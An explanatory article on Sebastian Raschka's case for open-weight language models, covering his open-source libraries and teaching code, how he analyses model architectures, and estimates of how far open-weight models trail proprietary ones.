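# Sebastian Raschka on open-weight models and open-source AI tools

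## Who Raschka is and why he favours open models

Sebastian Raschka is an engineer, author and teacher who works on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Readers know him mostly for books in which he builds LLMs from scratch and for his research newsletter, *Ahead of AI*. In July 2026, he celebrated the newsletter's 200,000th subscriber in *Blog and Notes*. He also consistently advocates open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns input into output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The owner of a proprietary model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a product or a paid interface.

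Raschka came to the subject from statistics. He told Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Sebastian Raschka on the state of open LLMs* that a graduate class in pattern classification around 2012 got him started, and he worked on drug discovery before joining the statistics department of the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2018. He says on his website that he left because research, grant writing and teaching pulled him in too many directions, and because he could not imagine teaching much the same classes for thirty more years. In 2022 he moved to Lightning AI, a New York start-up, where he became the main maintainer of LitGPT, an open-source library for training and running language models. About three years later he began working for himself, and he now writes, makes teaching videos and codes with collaborators. He also sits on the Open Source Board at Wisconsin–Madison, according to Manning's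 *about the author*.

Raschka has a stake in the argument about openness. Much of what he teaches and sells involves taking models apart, which he can only do when their makers publish them.

### What a developer can release

"Open" can mean different things depending on what the developer releases. Anyone with the weights can run the model, or pay a hosting company to run it, and can fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular task or style. Weights are useless without the architecture (the model's layers, how they connect and what each computes), so developers normally publish both, along with the code that runs the finished model. Someone with only the architecture could study the design and build an untrained copy. A researcher trying to reproduce the model, or to find out why it turned out as it did, would also want the training code, the data and the training recipe,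 meaning the data mixture, stages and settings that produced the weights.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, judges openness by four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. Katie Steen-James applies them to AI in the OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). She argues that weights alone give only some of these freedoms, and only in part. Users can change the model's behaviour, but they cannot inspect the data and code behind it to learn why it gives a certain answer. The OSI requires open-source AI to include the training code and either the data or a detailed account of how the developers built the dataset.

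Her example is Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers added new information to its training data and observed what the model memorised and forgot. With only the weights, they could still have trained the model further, but they would not have had the saved versions from earlier in training or been able to check what data it had already been trained on.

Well-known releases rarely go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the OSI asks for. That finding covers only those sixteen. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, introduces the same work with the example of a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* (2026), Lambert, who works on Olmo, named several more such projects.

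A model's licence sets what a user may legally do with its files. On the same podcast, Raschka attributed part of the popularity of Chinese open-weight models to their unrestricted licences. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma came with "strings attached", he said, recalling a rule that companies above some number of users must report to Meta. Half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's data carry an approved licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), but that does not mean they meet the Initiative's definition of open-source AI. RedMonk (2026), a firm of software industry analysts, points out that open-source licences rest on copyright and that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights, so such licences may not bind anyone.

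Raschka uses these terms loosely. In *AI and Open Source in 2023*, Raschka (2023) writes of "open-source (or rather openly available)" models, then switches between the two terms. In conversation in 2026, he still called Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, open source, though the titles of his written notes that year mostly use "open-weight". This matters less than it might, because most of what he argues for needs only the weights and a tolerable licence. In his own research, however, he does miss what open-weight releases leave out. In *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*, Raschka (2026) complains that technical papers "are often less detailed than they used to be", particularly for industry labs' open-weight models.

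### The case in 2023

In the 2023 article, written about a year after ChatGPT appeared, Raschka called open-source AI "the primary path forward for developing efficient and custom LLM solutions". He used "custom" to mean models that people fine-tune on their own data or on data from their field, and "efficient" to mean small. He was pleased that models of 1.3 to 7 billion weights, which run on a single graphics processor (GPU), were coming closer to the large proprietary ones. He wrote that open models as a whole still lagged behind the largest closed models, but that this might not be too concerning, since most people lacked the hardware to run models that large.

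Raschka's evidence for the small models is weaker than it looks. Further down, he warns that test questions may have leaked into training data, which inflates scores, and he names phi-1.5 and Mistral as concerns. Both are among the three models he has just praised.

His argument about shared progress is stronger. He writes that in open source the whole is greater than the sum of its parts, and there were good examples that year. Meta released the first Llama model under a restrictive licence, and outside groups soon built Alpaca, Vicuna and several other models from it. Zephyr, the third small model he praised, combined the work of several groups without any of them having to negotiate with the others. Lewis Tunstall and colleagues took the weights Mistral had published, tuned them to people's preferences using a new method from academic researchers, and got a chat model that seemed to beat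 a Llama model ten times its size.

Raschka's last reason is independence. He hoped that people would build alternatives "rather than just becoming more dependent on ChatGPT-like products" from big technology companies, and it saddened him that "some individuals are actively lobbying against open-source AI". He does not say who they are or address their reasons. In the 2023 article, he argues for the benefits of open models. He also discusses the problems of AI at length, including made-up answers, copyright and fake images, but never asks whether freely downloadable weights make any of them worse.

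Raschka qualifies his support for open source in two ways. He describes himself as a big proponent of it and, in the same sentence, "a big fan of well-designed products"; he used ChatGPT to fix his grammar and rephrase paragraphs. He also grants that it "may be unreasonable to demand that companies share their trade secrets", after noting with some regret that OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture and that Meta described the training data for the first Llama but not the second. So he wants good open models to exist but does not insist that every company open its own. The trouble with this position is that it leaves the "primary path forward" dependent on companies that publish weights by choice and can stop.

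### Free to download, expensive to run

When Raschka spoke to Lambert in July 2024, Meta had just released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. This was the sort of open model that had been missing in 2023. Everyone can use it for free, Raschka said, but "it's still expensive to run it". Even with the weights compressed, he and his colleagues needed eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and he guessed the cost at more than a hundred dollars an hour. He was more enthusiastic about the new licence, which allowed people to use Llama's outputs to improve other models. Meta had previously forbidden this. He had spent that weekend using Llama 3.1 to generate training examples for a tutorial, with much better results than before.

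For everyday work, Raschka switched between GPT-4 and Claude, both proprietary. He told Lambert he did not care much about speed: "I just want the best possible models." Lambert objected that speed matters a great deal to anyone building an application, because one question from a user can set off a series of requests to the model. Raschka agreed that building an application was a different use from his own. Privacy came up only in passing, when he mentioned a private model on one's own computer while discussing whether preference tuning makes answers more correct (he thought it does not).

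### Local or proprietary in 2026

By April 2026, privacy, speed and cost had become central to Raschka's case for open models. That month he talked for an hour with Alexander Hendorf, an adviser on AI and open-source strategy, at the Python conference PyCon DE in Darmstadt. The organisers published an automatic transcript as *Stop Waiting, Start Shipping*, with a machine-written summary. The summary makes his position sound like a rule, with local models for sensitive data and real-time applications, and proprietary models for complex tasks where performance outweighs privacy.

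His answers in the transcript are more tentative. On privacy, he compared using a local model to keeping files on a home server instead of with Google or Microsoft. He thought the issue was more pressing with language models, because AI companies need data and because people who use one system for everything give it information that it can connect. That makes local models more attractive "for certain things", but he asked "how far do you get?" by building everything on your own computer. At some point, he said, people give up some privacy for better performance, and that point depends on the application.

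In 2024 Raschka never cared about speed, but he later found a use where he did, much as Lambert had suggested. His wife speaks only English and his mother speaks little of it, so they had tried live translation through earphones, which he believed ran on a local model. The translation was worse than ChatGPT's would have been, but it arrived about two seconds after the speech, and speed matters more in a conversation. He added that the model must be small and the hardware right.

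Local models can be cheaper when use is heavy. Raschka's example was OpenClaw, an AI agent that people leave running around the clock. Paying a provider for every request then gets very expensive, and it might make sense to buy GPUs instead. Many people he knew found a Qwen model with 27 billion weights good enough for most of what they did. He described this as "like free", which is true of each further request once somebody has paid for the hardware and electricity. For lighter use, paying a provider can easily be cheaper. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers who work with open models, infrastructure and computing costs were the most common complaint, at 27%. Half of all the developers Mozilla surveyed used open and closed models side by side, as Raschka does.

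The summary differs most from the conversation in its treatment of "sovereignty", a company's control over its own systems. According to its machine-written text, the strategy for firms that want sovereignty and lower costs involves two open-source serving tools, vLLM and SGLang, and some basic fine-tuning in Python. Raschka mentioned all of these, but in reply to a question about what an engineer should know. When a manager in the audience asked for the best strategy to gain sovereignty and save money within twelve months, Raschka said he wished he had a good answer and that it depended on what the company did.

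By then, one of his reasons from 2023 applied less widely. Fine-tuning had been central to his argument for custom models, but he now said it was less popular with individuals and smaller companies. Models can take in so much text with each request that people put their examples and instructions there instead, which works just as well with a proprietary model. He would try an existing model first, open or proprietary, and fine-tune only to see whether that improved on it. The argument still holds for firms with one demanding use. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained Kimi K2.5 further for its own product, and Raschka thought the result worked much better there than the original. In September 2026 he published a note on why he would invest in this kind of further training.

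Raschka's worry about dependence had grown more specific. He told Hendorf that 99.9 percent of companies don't need to train a model from scratch and would waste a lot of money if they tried. He still wanted someone in Europe to keep doing it, so that a team with the knowledge exists "in case all the models become proprietary". This partly addresses the weakness in his 2023 position, though he did not say who should pay for the work.

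In *Stop Waiting, Start Shipping*, Hendorf (2026) concludes from the same conversation that open source is "not preference, it's prerequisite", because a company cannot really do its own further training on a closed model. Raschka said nothing so strong. Hendorf also reports that when he asked why Google and OpenAI release open models at all, Raschka's answer was hiring, rather than marketing or generosity. In the transcript, Raschka also gave marketing and being nice to the community as possible reasons, though he spent the most time on hiring. If every model were proprietary, he said, newcomers would have nothing to practise on, and companies would have to train each recruit from the beginning.

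## The software and teaching code he has published

Raschka published code for others to use well before he turned to language models. In August 2014 he started mlxtend, a library of machine-learning tools for the programming language Python. Raschka (2018) explains in *MLxtend* that he wanted to make common tools accessible to academics and data scientists in industry. He designed them to work with existing software, particularly scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning.

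Raschka's mlxtend library can help an analyst who has fifty columns of data about each customer and suspects that most are useless for predicting who will cancel. The analyst can add columns one at a time, each time keeping the one that most improves predictions on held-out data, or start with all fifty and remove them one by one. The library can also combine several models by training another model on their predictions, find items that shoppers often buy together, and test whether the difference in performance between two models could be due to chance. The tools for combining models accept any model that follows scikit-learn's conventions, so Raschka could extend scikit-learn without its maintainers' help.

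Raschka's *mlxtend* software has a BSD licence, which permits commercial use. He has made about 950 of the roughly 1,370 changes to the code since 2014, and more than a hundred other people made the rest. In spring 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS*, an index of open-source research software, showed almost a million downloads in a month and about 1,300 code repositories that depended on mlxtend. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often reinstall a package every time they run. Maintenance was light, with six people making 13 changes in the preceding year and 159 issues open, but the project is still active. In early December 2026, the latest version on its download page was 0.25.0, one release newer than in the spring.

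### From Lit-LLaMA to LitGPT

Lightning AI, Raschka's employer at the time, started Lit-LLaMA in March 2023, soon after Meta released the first Llama model. Meta had put the weights under a non-commercial licence and the code under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code to release that program under the GPL too. Most other machine-learning software uses more permissive licences, so projects that combined it with Meta's code ended up with incompatible terms. Lightning AI complained in its launch post, *The Age of Personal AI*, that this was already holding back experiments with Llama.

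Lightning AI therefore wrote its own version of the code, Lit-LLaMA, and released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It started from nanoGPT, a compact GPT implementation by Andrej Karpathy. The company acknowledged that Hugging Face's widely used transformers library already had a permissively licensed version of Llama, but it found that library hard to navigate. Lit-LLaMA's readability was as much a selling point as its licence.

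Even after the rewrite, Meta's research-only terms applied to anyone who ran the original weights with Lit-LLaMA. Lightning AI nonetheless advertised Lit-LLaMA as having "no strings attached", according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

Lightning AI no longer maintains Lit-LLaMA and sends users to its successor, LitGPT, which covers more than twenty models. A short command with a model's name downloads its weights. Further commands fine-tune the model on the user's own examples or run it as a web service that other programs can send requests to. LitGPT can also handle pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. The developers avoid layers of abstraction and keep each implementation in a single file, so a reader can follow the calculation from start to finish. Other groups have built on the code, including the makers of TinyLlama,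 a model with 1.1 billion weights, and a Microsoft team working on a new architecture called Samba.

Raschka was one of LitGPT's main authors. In a count from about mid-2025, Ecosyste.ms' *litgpt* lists 112 contributors and 1,373 changes, of which Carlos Mocholí made 406 and Raschka 328. Lightning AI asks researchers who use the software to cite the company, without naming individuals.

Development of LitGPT seems to have slowed but not stopped since Raschka left. Lightning AI released version 0.5.13 at the end of June 2026, and in July the software directory DEV.co showed 266 open issues. The newest models LitGPT supports date from mid-2025, and an older copy of its model list lacks only a few variants of Alibaba's Qwen3. Raschka found ten new open-weight architectures to write about in October 2026 alone, and running them requires other software.

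### Fine-tuning on one GPU

In 2023 the organisers of a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, chose LitGPT as the official starter kit. Competitors had to fine-tune an existing model on one GPU within 24 hours. Slides from NeurIPS list Raschka as one of ten advisers. Luca Antiga, who also contributed to LitGPT, was among the organisers. Raschka wrote *The NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge Starter Guide*, which took newcomers from installing the software to making a first submission.

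The competition had two tracks, one for GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory and one for GPUs with 40, according to *Winning Recipe for Finetuning LLMs* by Xebia, a firm that took part. Entrants could use only open base models and open, human-written data. The organisers scored the results first on public tasks and then on tasks the competitors had not seen. Their paper, *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025), reports that the winners used standard open-source libraries and concentrated on choosing their training data. The organisers also concluded that benchmarks are a limited way to judge such models.

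This fits Raschka's argument that small groups can make useful custom models. But every entry began with weights that had taken someone else far more than one GPU-day to produce. Alibaba was one company publishing such weights, and its speaker presented its models at the competition's session (Lu, 2023, *Qwen*).

LitGPT includes Microsoft's LoRA (low-rank adaptation), one of the methods that can make fine-tuning possible on one GPU. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the training software has to keep several extra numbers in memory for each one. LoRA saves memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them.

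Take one matrix in a language model, *W*, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. That makes 16,777,216 weights. The model multiplies *W* by a list of 4,096 numbers, *x*, to get another list of the same length. LoRA freezes *W* and puts two narrow matrices beside it. The first, *A*, has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and it reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 8. The second, *B*, has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and it expands those 8 numbers back to 4,096. (The 8 is the rank, and it is LitGPT's default.) Each narrow matrix has 32,768 weights, so the two together have 65,536, about 0.4% of the number in *W*. The output is now

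*Wx* + *s* × *BAx*

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor, equal to 2 under LitGPT's defaults.

*B* starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. For each training example, the software measures the error in the model's answer, works out how each number in *A* and *B* contributed to it, and adjusts only those numbers. After training, the user can multiply *B* by *A* to get a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, scale it and add it to *W*. The merged model is the same size as the original and runs just as fast. Alternatively, the user can keep *A* and *B* in a small separate file and have several such files for different tasks.

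By default, LitGPT does this to two matrices in each layer. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 32 layers with matrices of this size, so LitGPT trains about 4.2 million weights, or 0.06% of the model. However, *B* times *A* can express only a limited range of changes to *W*, so using LoRA means assuming that the new task doesn't need more than that.

All of this requires *W*, because the frozen matrix is used in every calculation and has to be in the GPU's memory during training. The owner of a proprietary model can run something similar for a customer, but the customer never gets the matrix and can only choose among the settings the owner offers.

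### Building a model to understand it

Raschka's best-known teaching code comes from his book *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)*. He explained the book's plan while he was still writing it, in the Super Data Science Podcast episode *Open-Source LLM Libraries and Techniques, with Dr. Sebastian Raschka* (2024). Readers first write the code that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then write attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, and assemble the whole architecture. They pretrain the model on a small scale, load weights that someone else has trained, and fine-tune the result to classify text or follow instructions. Raschka said that plenty of articles explain what LLMs do, but that there is a "clarity that comes when you actually code it from scratch" and see how the model behaves if you tweak a few things. A second book, published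 in June 2026, takes the same approach to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

A model that readers pretrain at home will never write very well, because it is trained on too little text. Once they load the open weights of GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, their own code produces fluent English.

The weights also help readers check their own code. They fit only a model with the right number of layers and the right matrix sizes, so some mistakes show up at once. To find subtler ones, such as a slight error in calculating each token's position, a reader runs the same text through their own version and a trusted one and compares the output numbers. These should match apart from tiny rounding differences. Reading the generated text is a less reliable check, because a model with a small error may still produce plausible sentences. In May 2026, Raschka gave a talk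 on implementing architectures from scratch, which included comparing new open-weight models against reference versions. Lightning AI had applied the same standard to Lit-LLaMA, promising that it was numerically equivalent to Meta's original.

The code for the first book is free on GitHub, and Raschka keeps adding to it. In *LLMs From Scratch Reaches 100,000 GitHub Stars*, he lists from-scratch versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo that are small enough to run locally and work with the book's training scripts. By 9 November 2026 the repository had 108,100 stars and 16,700 forks, according to Star History's *rasbt/LLMs-from-scratch*. That is eight times as many stars as LitGPT had in July and about twenty times as many as mlxtend had in the spring.

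Starring a repository only bookmarks it, though, and forking it only makes a copy. The counts suggest that a great many people are interested, but they don't measure how many finished the book or whether those readers learned more than they would have from a course without open weights. The exercise itself is a better argument that openness serves education, because nobody can do it without published weights.

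### What researchers do with weights

The evidence on research is firmer. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied what people do with open weights that they could not do otherwise. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They picked eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and searched for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. For each family they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers, 516 different ones in all. They kept the 242 whose use of a model required its weights, or 258 counting duplicates. For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers on closed models, nearly all on GPT-4 or Claude 3.

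They sorted the uses into seven kinds. Many papers fit more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Use of the weights | Share of papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of new text | 8% | No |
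| Combining models or parts of them | 8% | No |
| Testing hardware | 1% | No |

Researchers did little with closed models except write prompts and study the answers. They did this in all 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and none of those papers involved fine-tuning the models. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI's paid service. In June 2025, that service offered three training methods and a handful of settings. Customers could see a few measures of progress but not the model's internals. During the study, OpenAI cut the amount of data a customer could upload from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes. Raschka's worry about dependence is partly about changes like this.

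In one paper from the sample, researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. In another, from 2022, a university team modified GPT-2 to test a way of computing attention with less memory. At least seven other papers in the sample used that method, and LitGPT includes a later version of it.

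Miller and colleagues selected these papers because they needed weights, so the percentages don't show how much of AI research as a whole depends on them. The study also can't show what would have happened without open weights. Miller and colleagues point out that companies could give researchers much deeper access to closed models, though they have commercial reasons not to. The sample is also getting old, with no model family released after April 2024, and anyone studying the behaviour of the most capable models had to use closed ones. I still think the study is good evidence for the narrower claim that weights make possible many kinds of experiment that prompting does not.

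### When the weights are too big to run

Downloadable weights are of little use to someone who can't run them. The largest Qwen3 model that LitGPT supports has 235 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 470 gigabytes, so running it requires several data-centre GPUs. The smallest has 0.6 billion weights and takes up 1.2 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary laptop.

Raschka works with small models. His from-scratch versions of Llama and Qwen implement the smaller variants, and in August 2026 he published a project that builds a detector for AI-written text, from collecting the data to running the finished model locally. Most researchers in the CSET sample also kept to moderate sizes, mostly between 7 and 70 billion weights, which Miller and colleagues thought would run on a single GPU or a small cluster.

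Compression also reduces the memory a model needs. The 7-billion-weight Llama needed about 26 gigabytes of GPU memory in Lit-LLaMA at full precision, 14 with half as many bits per weight, and 5 with four bits per weight. But one group in the CSET sample found that Llama 3 became significantly worse when compressed to very low precision.

For teaching, small models are a good answer to the objection because they share much of their design with the larger models in the same family, and a student can change something and quickly see what happens. But people who need what only the largest models can do still have to rent the hardware or pay a provider.

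## How he explains open-weight releases and measures their lag

The most popular article in Raschka's newsletter is *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, which surveys open-weight designs. He first published it in July 2025 and has kept extending it. Its subtitle now runs from DeepSeek V3 to GLM-5, which came out in February 2026. Like most of his writing on new models, the article depends on a routine that only works when the weights are public.

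### From configuration file to diagram

Raschka first reads the developer's technical report, if there is one. When it leaves things out, he opens the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, the site where most developers post their weights. The file lists settings such as the number of layers and which of them use the whole text. He then reads the reference code that runs the model in Hugging Face's transformers library because "working" code, as he puts it, doesn't lie. That seems right, because a missing step can go unnoticed in a report but not in working code.

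In April 2026 he demonstrated the routine on Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, in a keynote transcribed in PyCon DE's *From Scratch to Scale*. He changed code he had already written for Qwen3, setting by setting, to match Gemma's configuration file. When he prompted the resulting model for a short introduction to large language models, it produced nonsense, partly in another language. To find the mistake, he compared his version with the transformers library's version, layer by layer, as both ran.

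The mistake was in RMSNorm, a step that divides a list of numbers by their typical size so that they don't grow or shrink out of control as they pass through the model. In Qwen3, the step then multiplies each number by a learned weight, *w*, whereas Google's code multiplies it by 1 + *w*. So where Gemma's file holds 0.2, Raschka's borrowed code was multiplying by 0.2 instead of 1.2. After he fixed this, the two versions matched, first on small random weights and then on the real ones.

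The change appears in the code, but as far as Raschka could recall, Google's paper doesn't explain it. He thinks it makes training more stable, because *w* can start at zero.

He shortens this process for some models. By the time of the keynote he had diagrams of more than fifty, and many designs were so similar that he could adapt an earlier drawing using only the configuration file. He could automate parts of the work but prefers to do it by hand because his aim is to learn. None of these steps work for proprietary models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

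In March 2026 Raschka collected his diagrams, which had been scattered across many posts, on one website, the *LLM Architecture Gallery*. He writes in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* that he draws them to answer concrete questions, such as how many layers attend to the full text. Each model's card has a diagram and a fact sheet, and most cards link to the model's configuration file and report. A comparison tool shows two models side by side. The gallery held 102 models on 5 September 2026. By late November it had cards for 29 models released after that date, so the total was probably about 130.

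For example, the card for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot made it by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3, and converting 24 of its 93 attention layers to a more efficient kind.

### What Trinity's attention layers save

Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, compared ten releases from late January to mid-February. He began with Trinity Large, from Arcee AI, an American start-up he hadn't been following. The model has 400 billion weights but uses only 13 billion per token, because its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The computer still has to store all 400 billion weights, but the amount of calculation is closer to that of a much smaller model.

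Trinity also reduces the computation needed for attention. A full attention layer compares every token with every other. For an input of 256,000 tokens, Raschka's example, that is 256,000 × 256,000, or about 65.5 billion pairs. A local layer in Trinity compares each token only with a window of 4,096 recent ones, which is 256,000 × 4,096, or about 1.05 billion pairs, 1.6% as many.

A model with only local layers would have trouble using something from much earlier in a long document. Arcee therefore included one full layer for every three local ones. Averaged over the four, the share of pairs left is

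(3 × 1/62.5 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.26

or about 26% of what four full layers would need. Nearly all of the remaining work is in the one full layer. (This sum ignores the fact that a token can only look backwards. Counting just the earlier tokens gives about 27%.) Gemma 3 has five local layers for each full one, and with Trinity's window that ratio would leave 18%. With inputs shorter than 4,096 tokens, the local layers save nothing.

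They also save memory. While generating text, a model stores some intermediate numbers for every earlier token in a KV cache (for "keys" and "values") to avoid recalculating them. A local layer only has to keep the part of the cache inside its window. Raschka told the PyCon DE audience that reducing the KV cache was the main thing the recent designs had in common, because reasoning models and agents produce long texts.

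The gallery estimates how much the cache grows with each token, and for some models a reader can check the figure from the card. Domyn Edge, a model with 3.9 billion weights, has 24 local layers that each store 2 kibibytes per token and 12 full layers that each store 8, which adds up to the card's figure of 144 kibibytes per token. After 1,024 tokens the local windows are full, and the cache grows by only 96 kibibytes per token. At 262,144 tokens, the longest input Domyn recommends, the cache takes up about 24 gibibytes, roughly three times as much memory as the weights at two bytes each. Multiplying the card's figure by the number of tokens would give 36 gibibytes.

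### Why the diagrams don't explain the scores

Despite its refinements, Trinity's base model (the version before fine-tuning) performed practically the same as the base model of GLM-4.5, an older and slightly smaller model. Raschka took this comparison from Arcee's own report. He concludes the article by saying that many different architectures work well, and that performance is "likely not attributed to the architecture design itself" but to the quality of the data and the training recipe.

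The survey contains some good evidence for this. Qwen3-Coder-Next has exactly the same architecture as Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-Next. Alibaba trained the earlier model further, and the result beat much larger models on coding tasks. Nanbeige 4.1, which has 3 billion weights, uses the same components as Meta's Llama 3.2 of that size, with minor differences in scaling. Raschka attributes most of Nanbeige 4.1's improvement over its predecessor to additional training.

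The "likely" in his conclusion is about as strong a claim as his evidence allows. The conclusion leaves out size, which he treats as important earlier in the article. He was unsurprised that Kimi K2.5 did better than Trinity, since it is 2.5 times as large, and he thought GLM-5 had improved on GLM-4.7 largely because Z.ai doubled the number of weights. He also could not separate the effects of architecture and data in these releases, because developers usually change both at once. Separating them requires training different designs on the same data. The latest such comparison he knew of for two common kinds of attention, in a 2024 DeepSeek paper, found that the design made some difference to performance.

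If he is right, developers usually withhold the part of a model that matters most to its quality. Raschka said at PyCon DE that the makers of Llama 4 and gpt-oss had released the architecture but not the training code, and that companies also avoid disclosing their datasets for legal reasons. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June 2026, came with a permissive licence, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists its training data and methods as undisclosed. So outsiders can't tell how much of its performance came from better data, or from test questions that ended up in the training data.

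The Kimi card has the same limitation. It shows which 24 layers Moonshot replaced, but it doesn't show how much the extra training contributed. Raschka's diagrams are therefore best at explaining how much memory a model needs to run, how that grows with the input, and how much calculation each token takes, which all matter to someone choosing a model for their own hardware. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, from July 2026, Raschka picked out poolside's Laguna S 2.1 as the most interesting release for him personally because it just fitted on his desktop machine. He was still waiting for more independent tests of its performance.

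A few developers do release enough to study the rest. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, rated Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron family highly for openness because their makers had published training data and detailed accounts of how they trained the models. In November 2026 Raschka added to the architecture gallery a research model that reuses the 48-layer backbone of a Qwen3 model. Its design gave him little reason to include it, and he said he did so for its technical report on data and controlled training experiments.

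### Sixty-four days or ninety-three

Outsiders have to judge a model mostly by its results when its recipe is secret. On 3 December 2026, after that day's announcements about AI and cryptography, Raschka set out to measure how long open-weight models take to match proprietary models' scores (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

For this he needed scores that he could compare over several years. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index change from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis calculates the Progress Index with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. The method can put two models on one scale even if they took different tests, provided enough other models took overlapping tests to connect them.

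Raschka measured the lag of each open-weight release in days. He counted from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high to the day the release's weights became public.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days. On 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December.

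The lag at release is fixed, but the lag today grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka gives the lag at release for earlier models as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The comparable figure for the latest release is 64 days. Comparing its current lag of 93 days with Kimi K3's 95 would wrongly suggest that almost nothing had changed.

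Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API, a paid interface for developers, on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. The lag is 52 days counting to the API launch and 64 counting to the release of the weights. I think 52 is the fairer number for comparing the companies, because Raschka dates proprietary models from when the public could first use them, but 64 is the right one for anyone who needs the weights.

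A lag in days also depends heavily on small differences in score. The best proprietary score rises in steps, when a company releases a better model, so an open-weight model that just misses one step is compared with the model that set the previous one. Kimi scored only 14 points more than Ergo, but the proprietary models that first reached those two levels came out 84 days apart. Raschka gives no margin of error for the scores. On 3 December the leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi. Raschka's method only looks backwards, so it doesn't predict when an open-weight model will reach that score.

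### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026. It measured performance with its own combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, the researchers counted back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

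The average lag depends on the definition of "significantly." The researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and they counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5, but Kimi's uncertainty range ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so the two can count as a match under Epoch AI's rule. When the researchers required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grew to six months.

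Raschka's rule is much closer to the strict one. Epoch AI's average also includes the weeks between releases, when the lag is growing, so it is more like his 93 days than his 64. The closest comparison is therefore between a lag of six months in early 2026 and one of three months on 3 December. Open-weight models may have caught up in between, but the two indices combine different tests, and the December figure is for a single day rather than an average.

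Estimates of the lag in particular skills tend to be longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index for cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index, since Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month earlier, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture.

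Even within cybersecurity, the lag depends on the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the summer. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it did about as well as models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill. On simulated attacks that a model has to plan and carry out by itself, the lag was nearly seven months. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the seven-month estimate as weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulations than short tasks and can't always tell whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

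A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The models that GLM-5.2 matched came out in November 2025 and February 2026. In April, two proprietary models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models", which is compatible with AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag.

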